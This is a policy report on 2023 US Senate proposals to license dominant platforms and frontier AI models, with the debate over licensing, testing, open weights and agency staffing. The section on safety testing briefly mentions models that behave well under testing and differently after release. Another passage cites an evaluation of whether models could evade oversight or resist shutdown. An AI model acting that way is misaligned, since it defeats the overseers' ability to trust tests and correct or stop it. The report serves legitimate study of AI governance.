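Under the bill's sixth title, an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms would license the companies operating the largest platforms, and a company could not legally run such a platform without a license. The license would belong to the operator rather than to a product, which settled a point that nobody had raised at the May hearing. To keep its license, an operator would have to certify to the office that its platform complied with the rest of the bill. Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* counted dozens of rules that an operator would have to meet.

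The office could revoke a license only if the operator had "engaged in repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that harmed people such as users, employees or communities, and had failed to take measures to address it. Warren had used nearly the same test in her Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, under which the government could have revoked the charters of giant corporations. By contrast, an agency could have withheld the license Altman had described to Kennedy from a company whose model failed a safety test, before the model had hurt anyone.

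Closing a service like Google Search would also have hurt hundreds of millions of users, so a commission would rarely, if ever, have used this power. The threat might still have given the commission leverage in negotiations. The Milken Institute considered the licensing requirement one of the bill's unique features and described it as a way to enforce the other rules.

### OpenAI under the Warren–Graham bill

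According to the Milken Institute, whether a platform was "dominant" depended on a combination of its net annual sales and its monthly active users in the United States. Neither measure reflects a model's capabilities. A company could train a model that met Altman's capability threshold without needing a license, because an unreleased model has no users or sales. The size test resembled Marcus's idea of requiring outside review before a product reached 100 million people, except that Marcus wanted the review before release.

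Tech Policy Press suggested that the bill might cover generative AI. Its content moderation rules, for example, might require an AI tool to tell users when it had blocked a prompt. The bill's definition of an algorithm also included software that generates content and covered that software "as it evolves over time," which suits models that developers keep updating after release.

ChatGPT had enough users in 2023 to be a plausible candidate for a license, but OpenAI's own sales were far smaller than those of Google or Amazon. Under the bill, a company controlled a platform if it had a right to at least 25 percent of the platform's profits. According to press reports in early 2023, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's future profits was well above that. If the commission had counted a controlling company's sales, OpenAI could have needed a license because of its deal with Microsoft, while an independent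 laboratory with an equally capable model would not.

The bill's privacy rules would have applied to OpenAI much more directly, because they did not depend on size. They bound any "covered entity," which included any company under the FTC's authority that collected, processed or transferred personal data. OpenAI held its customers' names, payment details and conversations, so it would have owed them duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. A developer that sold only to businesses would probably have been a covered entity too if it had trained its model on web pages containing personal information.

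In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of a small share of subscribers. The bill defined a breach as the exposure of even one piece of personal data to an unauthorized party, and included a section on penalties and damages for breaches. OpenAI might therefore have faced penalties for leaking a customer's billing address without having to assess whether its next model could help someone make a pathogen.

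### Why a new agency, and why not

In a one-page summary, the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2023) gave three reasons for creating a new body when the FTC and the Justice Department already enforced antitrust and consumer protection law. It said that the two agencies lacked the expert staff and resources for sustained regulation, that overseeing the entire economy made it hard for them to concentrate on platforms, and that they had mostly reacted to problems when the country needed long-term rules made in advance. The bill's findings added that Congress had often created a specialist regulator when a powerful and complex industry appeared.

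Warren and Graham were less critical of the existing agencies. They proposed that the FTC and the Justice Department share jurisdiction with their commission and help enforce the new law. In a joint New York Times article, quoted in IAPP's *US senators introduce bill to create regulatory agency for Big Tech platforms*, they promised an agency that would "prevent online harm, promote free speech and competition," and protect privacy and national security. The Washington Times (2023) report on the bill mentioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, apparently as a model. Graham had made the same comparison for AI at the May hearing.

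The breadth of these aims drew much of the criticism. CCIA (2023), a trade group whose members included Google, Amazon and Meta, argued in August that more bureaucracy would not help the United States compete with foreign adversaries, and that whoever held power could use the new agency for political ends. Its president, Matt Schruers, also pointed out that the whole economy uses technology, which weakens the sponsors' case. Bennet's office had faulted the FTC for having to cover every industry, but an agency for digital technology would face much the same problem, especially if it covered AI, which banks, hospitals and schools all use.

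Conservative critics worried about the bill's effect on speech. Blaze Media's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* presented S. 1671 as a plan to police speech and behavior online and compared it to a disinformation board that the Biden administration had abandoned. The concern had some basis, because the bill allowed the commission to make the largest platforms assess and reduce the spread of "harmful content" but did not define the term. PYMNTS, a business news site, had noted in 2022 that the rules on content moderation might conflict with platforms' existing legal protection. The 2023 text did not mention Section 230, so the courts would have had to decide how that protection applied to lawsuits under the new law.

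Bennet and Welch had included some safeguards in the bill. The findings called for regulation consistent with the First Amendment, and the commission had to promote a diversity of views. It could decline to regulate platforms below a certain size, and it had to tailor its rules to the size and dominance of each company. After five years, an independent panel chosen by the President and both parties' leaders in Congress would recommend whether the commission should continue. Most of these provisions left the decision to the commissioners, so they would have restrained an ambitious commission less than a cautious one.

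The sponsors publicly defended the wide mandate as an advantage. On a panel covered in TechTarget's *Senators defend new federal agency for tackling big tech*, Bennet and Welch argued that a single agency was the best way to deal with AI, social media, data privacy and competition together. All four senators made a similar case in a January 23, 2024 letter to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who had held a series of forums on AI the previous autumn. Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) wrote that "this moment requires a new federal agency" and offered both bills as ways to create one.

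The senators argued in the letter that AI would strengthen the same companies and worsen the harms they already caused. According to the Office of Senator Peter Welch, they warned that AI tools threatened children's well-being and could stifle competition. This was a new way to present the Warren–Graham bill, whose launch announcement had not mentioned AI. The argument was reasonable for Google, Microsoft and Meta, which ran dominant platforms and also developed AI. It was less convincing for specialist laboratories such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or for dangers unrelated to a company's hold over its users.

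### What became of the bills

Schumer did not take up either plan. S. 1671 never left the Commerce Committee, and LegiScan lists no action on S. 2597 after its referral to Judiciary. The four senators had written to Schumer together, but they never merged their bills, and a joint effort was harder because the bills were in different committees. The Warren–Graham bill was the more bipartisan of the two, but Graham was its only Republican sponsor. The groups that endorsed it, such as Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress and the Open Markets Institute, were mostly progressive or anti-monopoly.

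Both bills expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025, and nobody appears to have reintroduced either in 2025 or 2026. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had previously proposed a digital platform commission, published a new design for one in March 2025. IDDP's *Imagining a New Digital Regulator* (2026), a bibliography from George Washington University, notes that the group now suggests putting digital platforms and AI tools under the same agency.

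## The dispute over whether licensing would work

In the ten weeks after Altman testified, AI companies, researchers and advocacy groups took sides on licensing. Most supporters attached conditions, and some experts who wanted strict rules asked for something other than a license.

### Supporters and opponents in the summer of 2023

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor, backed Altman nine days after the hearing. According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted a new agency to license the most powerful models before deployment. The agency would learn how developers had tested their models and would set safety requirements for them.

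Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that Microsoft proposed licensing both AI models and the data centers that train and run them, with a "know your customer" rule like the one banks follow. *Governing AI*, the company's policy blueprint of May 25, added a license for the computers that run AI in control of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. An operator would have to build in a second way for people to stop the system, in case the application's own safety brake failed. Microsoft rents out data centers and could have gained from such rules, although it said infrastructure operators could qualify with their own equipment.

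In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a more detailed case. Its 24 authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included academics, think-tank researchers and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed that the government start with safety standards, registration and reporting. Licenses to deploy a model widely, and perhaps to develop one, might come later. The paper argued that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI, and that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

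Their version of a development license addressed how an agency could judge a model before anyone had trained it, a question Altman had left open. The license would depend on the company's conduct, such as how it guarded against theft and assessed risks before a training run. They thought a deployment license alone might come too late, because thieves could steal a model before its release and companies often use new models internally first. They pointed out that experimental aircraft already need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

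On July 25 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from three more witnesses. *The Future is Here* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists their recommendations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for a secure supply chain for AI hardware, more money for measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, recommended licenses along with standards, independent audits and liability, and advised against publishing large trained models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a kill switch in AI systems and the recall of systems that broke the rules.

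Of the three, only Bengio recommends licenses in this summary. Amodei's testing regime could have led to a license if the agency could block models that failed, but the summary does not mention such a power. Blumenthal said he welcomed ideas for licensing, testing and auditing. He dismissed the voluntary safety promises the White House had just obtained from AI companies as unspecific and unenforceable.

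Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported that Google and IBM both preferred to rely on the expertise of existing agencies, and that IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle" for the many companies that build and use AI. Stability AI, which published its models for others to download, was hesitant about a license that would let only a few firms continue advanced research. Meta, the largest company publishing its models, had not taken a position.

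Other opponents of licensing did not sell AI models. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023) that governments could not enforce licenses. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power. Free-market groups such as the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute also opposed licensing. R Street's article, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, treated licenses as part of a wider wave of unwelcome AI rules.

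### Capture and the cost to small firms

Alex Ratner, the chief executive of Snorkel AI, called Altman's licensing proposal "self-serving" within a day of the hearing. In BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023), he said it would reserve AI for a chosen few companies like OpenAI. A small firm has to spread the cost of complying over fewer customers and has fewer people to do the work. Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees specializing in the governance of new technologies, which GeekWire described as a natural barrier to future competitors.

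In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a legal and technical study from Stanford, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues cited an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $985 million, and a finding that makers of new high-risk medical devices faced serious competition only from established firms. They also cited a July 2023 article from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, on the danger that licensing would be too expensive for smaller developers. The drug figure covers all research and development, however, so it overstates the cost of regulation. In 2023 nobody knew what an AI license would cost, because nobody had decided which tests it would require.

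Kapoor and Narayanan thought that market concentration would make AI more dangerous. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a single security flaw affects all of them. Every employer that uses the model could reject the same job applicant because it ranks that person poorly. A few developers would also decide what their chatbots may discuss, and so influence what the public regards as acceptable opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the companies' lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture already under way.

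Supporters mainly responded by proposing to exempt almost everyone. Microsoft said it wanted to regulate only the few models at the edge of current capabilities, so a start-up could build a product on a licensed model without its own license. Hawley told Axios he did not want an onerous license that only the biggest corporations could get. Blumenthal agreed that smaller companies had to be able to comply and said there was a way to do this, but did not describe it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller organizations. To prevent regulatory capture, they proposed making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, rotating staff, and involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking.

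Some critics of the large technology companies saw licensing as a way to restrain them. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak wrote that a company has a stronger reason to obey a regulator whose approval it needs than one that can only fine it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) described a similar incentive for drug companies. Drug companies make most of their profit from new products, so even a successful one wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next product. AI developers, which release new models every few months, would have the same reason to cooperate, but years of dealing with the same officials would also give them many chances to win those officials over.

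The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* compared AI licenses to occupational licenses, which it said reduce competition and often do little for quality or safety. It recommended that any licensing law make allowances for small businesses and open-source developers, and expire unless there was strong evidence that it worked. Guha and colleagues found the evidence on occupational licensing more mixed, since some studies showed better service after states began to license previously unregulated health care jobs. The comparison is loose because a frontier license would apply to a handful of companies that can already afford enormous training runs, not to thousands of workers such as hairdressers. The concern about small firms applies more strongly to a broad license, such as the one Marcus proposed for every generative AI system in public use.

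### Drawing the line

Exempting small firms works only if the law can identify the models that matter. Microsoft said the best basis for a license was what a model could do or the specific risks it posed. Because measuring these needed more research, it proposed using compute in the meantime. Experts told Axios that compute was a faulty measure because more of it does not necessarily mean more risk. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said risk also depends on other things, such as the quality of the training data and whether a model can access the internet. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested compute as a first filter, and acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a law.

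Guha and colleagues predicted that a compute threshold would miss important models because smaller ones kept matching larger ones. In 2023, they cited a company's claim to have matched GPT-2 XL, a four-year-old model, with a small fraction of the compute. That showed how efficiently a developer could catch up with old models, but it was weak evidence about frontier models.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted that better data and new algorithms, as well as more computing power, could produce a leading model, so a law with the same computing threshold as Biden's 2023 order could come to exempt some of the most capable models. They wanted regulators to refine the definition of a frontier model as they learned which training runs produced dangerous ones. Carpenter and Ezell noted that critics already faulted the American and European definitions for covering too many kinds of system or too few.

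Altman had warned in May 2023 that the compute threshold might have to fall. A lower threshold would cover more of the leading models, but also weaker models from developers who use compute less efficiently. A start-up could then need a license for a mediocre model while a more efficient competitor trained a better one below the threshold.

Congress could avoid some of this by licensing companies. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a government can license either an activity or the organization that carries it out. Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024 that the companies behind the main general-purpose models were generally well known, so finding the leading developers would not be hard. But the agency would still need a way to decide which of a licensed company's models to examine.

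Deciding when a model counts as new is also difficult. Developers often update their models to fix bugs or keep up with changing conditions, and an update can alter what a model does. Guha and colleagues asked how large an update would have to be before the developer had to apply again. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA has explored a partial solution in which a manufacturer describes its planned changes in advance and the original approval covers them.

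Carpenter and Ezell pointed out that a customer may change a model by training it further on new data or connecting it to software that lets it do more. An agency that licensed only the original developer could miss dangers that appeared later. Licensing each customer would cover many businesses that lack both the expertise and the access to test the model properly. A drug is easier to regulate because patients take the same molecule that the company tested.

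### Testing whether a model is safe

A regulator that grants licenses based on safety needs a way to measure safety. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs, and Ezell asked why safety-based licensing works for medicines. They used "approval regulation" to mean a system that requires testing and gives the regulator the power to block a product. Companies test more under this system because the regulator usually demands more evidence than they would.

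The FDA can rely on drug tests because it mostly knows what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often and how badly drugs damage it. A trial can involve enough patients to estimate the probability of such harm. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes for calculating the odds, and some possible harms may be ones that nobody has imagined yet.

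Developers often look for dangers by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compared this to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams can likewise miss dangers they have not thought of. Test results can also mislead if the test questions were in a model's training data, or if a model learns to behave well under testing and acts differently after release.

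Guha and colleagues also raised the problem that the developer of a general-purpose model does not know all of its uses in advance, whereas engineers can design a crash test because they know how people use cars. This is a serious objection to any agency that would certify a model as safe for every purpose. It matters less for a license like the one Altman described, because an agency could test whether a model can copy itself or help make a pathogen without knowing what else customers will do with it.

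Anderljung and colleagues proposed two assessments, one of a model's dangerous capabilities and one of how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. The results would decide how the developer could release it:

- If a severe risk was extremely unlikely, the developer could release the model without further frontier restrictions. Their example was a chatbot that answered elementary-school biology questions.
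- If the tests found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model closely, perhaps for 12 months, and limit who could obtain a copy.
- If only some uses were dangerous, the developer would add safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities.
- If safeguards could not reliably contain a severe risk, the developer would not release the model. It would protect the model from theft and consider deleting it.

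This plan gave an agency more choices than approval or refusal, but it still depended on good tests. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing methods were at an early stage and relied too much on the judgment of individual testers. Microsoft's blueprint gave a more reassuring example, in which an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that they could not evade human oversight or resist being shut down. That conclusion applies only to those models and the methods used to test them.

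Guha and colleagues also doubted that models were the right thing to control. In a widely reported exercise at MIT, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour to get the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on making them. Guha and colleagues found much the same guidance on Wikipedia. They suggested that closer control of laboratories and raw materials might do more to prevent an attack. Anderljung and colleagues partly agreed. They wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, and they would count a capability as dangerous only if the model significantly increased the risk of harm. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much a model could add to the risk. The Wikipedia comparison concerned the chatbots of 2023 and does not settle the question for the far more capable models of 2026.

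Despite their criticisms, Carpenter and Ezell thought approval regulation might still work for AI. The FDA's system took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but officials gained the power to review drugs before sale only in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Methods of testing drugs improved over the same period. Registration and incident reports might similarly teach regulators what to test in AI. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged that this gradual approach has a large flaw, because a society may not recover from the worst harms well enough to learn from them.

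By 2024 some supporters of approval regulation had adopted a similar sequence. *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) favored it for frontier AI but listed several steps that governments should seriously pursue first. The lack of an agreed standard remained a problem in 2026. That July the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that under a White House vetting process, companies had withheld models and later released them without anyone knowing "what would make them safe enough to release."

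### Open models and foreign developers

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. If a government later revoked the developer's license, it could not recall the copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites in violation of Meta's terms.

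Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organization RAND, concluded that the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Critics saw a danger to open development as a whole. Adam Thierer of R Street called LLaMA the "canary in the coal mine," according to Axios. Guha and colleagues noted that much of what the public knew about large models came from open research, and that outsiders find flaws a company may miss. A license that discouraged publication could therefore reduce the information available to regulators.

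Kapoor and Narayanan focused on people who would ignore the law. They wrote that the knowledge needed to train a large model was already widespread and that costs were falling fast. Training an image classifier to the same level of performance had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 processors over 60 days. The rental prices they quoted imply a cost of about $800,000 to $2.3 million, and they assumed a bulk buyer would pay near the lower end or less. They concluded that licensing the most powerful models would gain "at most" a few years before too many people could afford to build equivalents.

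Carpenter and Ezell agreed that better algorithms could bring in many smaller developers, but noted that training a frontier model was becoming more expensive. Both can be true, because matching last year's best model gets cheaper even as surpassing this year's gets more expensive. The largest training runs need large data centers, whose owners could notice and report them. Microsoft's proposed data center license would have let the government require such reports. Thierer argued in TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* that finding unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance. That fear is more justified for small training runs than for the largest ones, which only a limited number of facilities can handle.

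Foreign developers are a harder problem. An American license could stop American companies from publishing their weights, but not Chinese ones, and Thierer doubted that China would follow the same rules. Guha and colleagues expected foreign developers to be hard to control even if American allies adopted similar licenses. Carpenter and Ezell added that laboratories and data centers might move to countries with weaker rules. At the July hearing, according to Crowell & Moring, Russell thought senators had slightly overstated the Chinese threat, because China mainly produced "copycat" systems less sophisticated than the originals. But rivals can catch up quickly. Anderljung and colleagues calculated that DeepMind, based in London, had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. If other countries did not adopt similar rules, the few years that Kapoor and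 Narayanan allowed might shrink to months.

A license might still slow down imitators, who cannot learn from a model's answers until they have access to it. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 using an OpenAI model's answers to train a version of LLaMA that resembled ChatGPT, although later research suggested that this method did not reproduce the larger model's full abilities. Even a few months' delay could help if defenders used a new model first, for example to repair vulnerable software before attackers had an equivalent tool.

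The critics' two main objections are hard to reconcile in their strongest forms, because a license that anyone can evade would not give OpenAI and Microsoft a lasting monopoly. But weaker versions of both could plausibly be true, since law-abiding American start-ups might obey the rules and fall behind while criminals and foreign companies ignored them.

### Staffing the agency

Blumenthal had warned in May that companies would outmaneuver a poorly funded agency. Anderljung and colleagues linked this risk to regulatory capture, because officials who know less than the companies come to depend on them for information. They wanted governments to prioritize hiring AI experts. They praised TechCongress, which places engineers and computer scientists in congressional offices as advisers, but thought it was unlikely to be enough.

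Carpenter and Ezell noted that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators received hundreds or thousands of indicators about each large bank every quarter. No comparable system existed for AI developers. Regulators also struggle to make companies finish required work. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

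The FDA had authorized more than 500 medical devices that used AI by October 2022, which shows that an existing agency can license AI in a field it knows. Guha and colleagues argued that a single AI agency would struggle to use such expertise without duplicating it, and recommended against creating one. They preferred reports of harmful incidents, along with outside audits under government supervision. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter version of their study, they wrote that these methods would let the government check companies' claims without drastically increasing its own capacity. But they thought it was notoriously hard to keep auditors independent of the companies they examine.

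Medical expertise would not help the FDA decide whether a general-purpose model could attack a power grid. A small office for frontier models could coexist with the sector agencies, and it would need far fewer people than bank supervision because it would deal with only a few companies. Its main difficulty would be hiring, because those companies would want the same people. Guha and colleagues expected a growing number of models to meet any fixed standard, which would gradually overload such an office unless it kept revising the standard.

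A licensing agency would need even more staff to review models quickly. The FDA's median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency was relying on weaker evidence. Either pace would be too slow for a company that releases several frontier models a year.

### Free speech and the pace of rulemaking

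The day after Altman testified, BigDATAwire reported that Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the video game company Epic Games, objected to licensing on constitutional grounds. He considered a government license to write code as abhorrent as a license to write or speak. The First Amendment makes courts hostile to prior restraints, government measures that block speech before it happens. If a model counts as speech, an agency that blocks its release could be imposing a prior restraint.

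*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examined this question in detail. Scher worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, and the study favored strict controls. The closest precedent it discussed came from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export encryption software, including the code of his program Snuffle. A federal district court ruled that his code was speech. In Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the form a computer runs, because object code does not communicate with people. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not a binding precedent.

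Mark and Scher concluded that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. People can read and discuss an algorithm, while the weights are a huge collection of numbers that only a computer can use. Even if courts did protect the weights, Mark and Scher expected an approval system to survive if its procedures gave companies enough safeguards. They were much less confident that courts would let the government classify AI research as secret. To stop a scientist from publishing, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The law remains unsettled, so the first company to lose a license would probably test it in court.

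Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. The FTC could not require AI developers to get a license without that authority, which supported the senators' decision to seek a new statute. Mark and Scher also advised that the law should specify what a developer is entitled to and when, so that a company refused a license would know what it could challenge.

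They identified slow rulemaking as the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted Congress rather than regulators to answer the hard questions, so that the agency's power would be easier to predict. But if Congress had put a threshold of 10^26 operations in a statute, lowering it would have required another act. An agency could change the threshold by rule, but even that could take more than a year, as a new code could have under the Bennet–Welch bill.

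## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline for a "U.S. AI Act." AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the outline September 7. The senators announced it the next day. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections," according to Covington's blog Inside Privacy. He told the Connecticut news site CT Insider that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready for Congress by the end of the year.

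The outline had five headings, on licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and consumers and children. The license it proposed would have applied directly to AI models, unlike the Warren–Graham license, which depended on the size of a platform.

### The licensing clause

In the text posted by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, five sentences describe the license. Two groups of companies would have to register with "an independent oversight body": those developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," with GPT-4 as the example, and those developing models for high-risk situations, with facial recognition as the example. A developer could hold a license only if it maintained four programs:

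- risk management, meaning a process for finding dangers and reducing them
- testing before deployment
- data governance, meaning control over the data a company collects and uses for training
- reporting of adverse incidents

The body could audit companies seeking licenses and would cooperate with other enforcers. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same law. The body would also monitor and report on technological developments and AI's economic effects, including on jobs. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, which would partly address Hawley's complaint in May that agencies end up serving the industries they oversee.

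The senators did not clearly separate registering from licensing. Under a heading that proposed a licensing regime, they first said only that companies should register, then made registering information about models one of the "licensing requirements." This could mean that a company needed only to file its information and keep the four programs running, much like the reporting duty that Biden imposed the following month. It could also mean that a company needed the body's permission. The second reading is more likely, because auditing companies "seeking licenses" would have little point if the body had to grant every request. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) also took the text to mean that a company would have to register and then pursue a license.

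Blumenthal and Hawley listed no grounds for refusing or revoking a license. All four conditions concern how a company manages itself, and a careful company could meet them with a dangerous model. Suppose a company's tests showed that its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the company recorded the result, warned its customers and released the model anyway. It would have a testing program and arguably a risk-management program. To refuse the license, an official would have to argue that the company had managed the risk badly, without any standard for how much risk was too much. Under the plan Altman had described in May, the model would have failed a test.

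The framework seems to license companies, since they register and face the audits. But pre-deployment testing happens model by model, and the senators did not explain whether a licensed company had to return to the oversight body with each new model.

The framework also set no threshold for "sophisticated." Its example, GPT-4, was the leading model at the time, so it could be read in two ways. If a model counted as sophisticated because it was as capable as GPT-4, the number of covered developers would grow every year as others caught up. If it counted because it was near the frontier, GPT-4 itself would eventually no longer be covered.

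The second group made the license much broader than Altman's, because many companies sell facial recognition, including some small ones. In May, IBM had wanted rules based on how people use AI, while Altman wanted a license based on what a model can do. Blumenthal and Hawley used both tests. They also required a model's developer to register, even though customers usually decide how to use the model. A company that published a harmless image-recognition model might have had to register after a police department adapted it to identify suspects. The outline did not exempt small firms, researchers or open models, although Hawley had said that summer that he did not want a license only the biggest corporations could get.

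Most of the harms on the senators' list had come up at the May hearing, including invasions of privacy, discrimination, fake images and election interference. The list did not include biological weapons or models that escape human control, which were Altman's main reasons for a license. The oversight body could perhaps have dealt with these risks through the testing requirement, but the outline did not specify what companies should test for.

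The framework also left open where the body would sit within the government. Under the transparency heading the senators called it "the new oversight body," and GigaLaw's *Bipartisan Senators Introduce Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reports that in interviews they spoke of creating an independent federal office. A new office could still sit inside an existing institution, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sits within the Federal Reserve System. At the September hearing Blumenthal said that people could call the entity many things and mentioned that Connecticut had an Office of Artificial Intelligence. He and Hawley proposed no budget, staff size or method of choosing its leaders, whereas the Bennet–Welch bill specified all of these except the total number of staff.

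### Liability, exports, transparency and children

Under the second heading, the oversight body and private plaintiffs could hold companies liable when their AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other "cognizable harms" (harms a court will recognize). Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI, which the two senators had also proposed in a separate bill. It would also prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

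On national security, the senators wanted export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries that grossly violate human rights. The Biden administration had restricted sales of some advanced chips to China since October 2022, so the larger change would have been extending controls to the models themselves. This could have seriously affected companies such as Meta that publish their models' weights, because a strict limit on transfers to China would amount to a ban on publishing them. The senators did not address the effect on published weights.

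Under the framework's transparency rules, developers would have to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate the model. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and of the harm they caused.

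For consumers, the senators proposed "safety brakes," a term borrowed from Microsoft. They used it for measures such as telling people that an AI system was making a decision about them and giving them the right to a human review, not for emergency shutoffs. They also wanted consumers to control how AI systems use their personal data, and called for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children without specifying them.

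Most of these rules did not depend on a license, so Congress could have passed them separately. On September 12, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a separate bill with Hawley, Coons and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, to ban deceptive AI-generated content about candidates in federal elections.

### A license for Blumenthal and lawsuits for Hawley

In May, Blumenthal had worried that an agency might lack the money and expertise to enforce the law, and Hawley had asked why Congress didn't just let people sue. The framework addressed both concerns. Both men had been state attorneys general, which made this easier. At the September hearing, Blumenthal mentioned their "deep and abiding affection" for state attorneys general's enforcement powers and said private lawsuits and federal enforcement were both very important.

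The combination made practical sense because a license could address disasters that nobody can sue over effectively afterward, while lawsuits would still be available if the agency was weak or captured. But licensing can also weaken lawsuits, because a company that has passed a government review will argue in court that it did everything the law required. American law is inconsistent on this argument. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most injury suits under state law, and in 2009 it decided that approval of a drug's label does not block a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate. Congress would have had to choose between these models for AI or leave the choice to the courts. If a license had protected companies from lawsuits, Hawley would have lost much of what he had bargained for.

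Crowell & Moring told its business clients that the right to sue could bring a "spate" of lawsuits against AI companies. Companies probably disliked this provision most. IBM, for example, wanted only expert agencies to enforce AI rules.

Hawley seemed less interested in the license than Blumenthal was. On September 12 he asked Brad Smith of Microsoft about jobs, the company's operations in China and children's use of its Bing chatbot. He pressed Smith to raise the chatbot's minimum age from 13, but Smith would not commit. When Smith said that he wasn't asking for trust and that this was why there should be a licensing obligation, Hawley answered that none existed yet.

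### The hearing of September 12, 2023

The hearing took place the day before Majority Leader Schumer's first private forum on AI. Smith testified with William Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The official record, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published in 2025, contains Blumenthal and Hawley's most detailed discussion of the license.

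Smith supported the framework almost without reservation. He considered a license "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not enough to deal with every harm. He said every agency that enforced the law would also need to learn to assess AI, since nobody wanted to move drug approval from the FDA to an AI agency. His one suggestion was that the framework do more to promote the use of AI, especially to make government services better and cheaper.

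Ossoff, who had asked Altman for a definition in May, now asked Smith whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it, or using it in a product. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy, though a company might also have to tell an independent authority when it began and finished a training run. He compared the license to the certificate that Boeing needs from the Federal Aviation Administration before it can sell a new airplane to United Airlines. The developer of a future "GPT-12" would need the license, but Microsoft would not need another one to put the model in its Office software.

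This answer was clearer than Altman's and, unlike his, did not require judging a model that nobody had trained yet. It did not address the theft or internal use of a model before its release, a gap that Anderljung and colleagues had identified in July.

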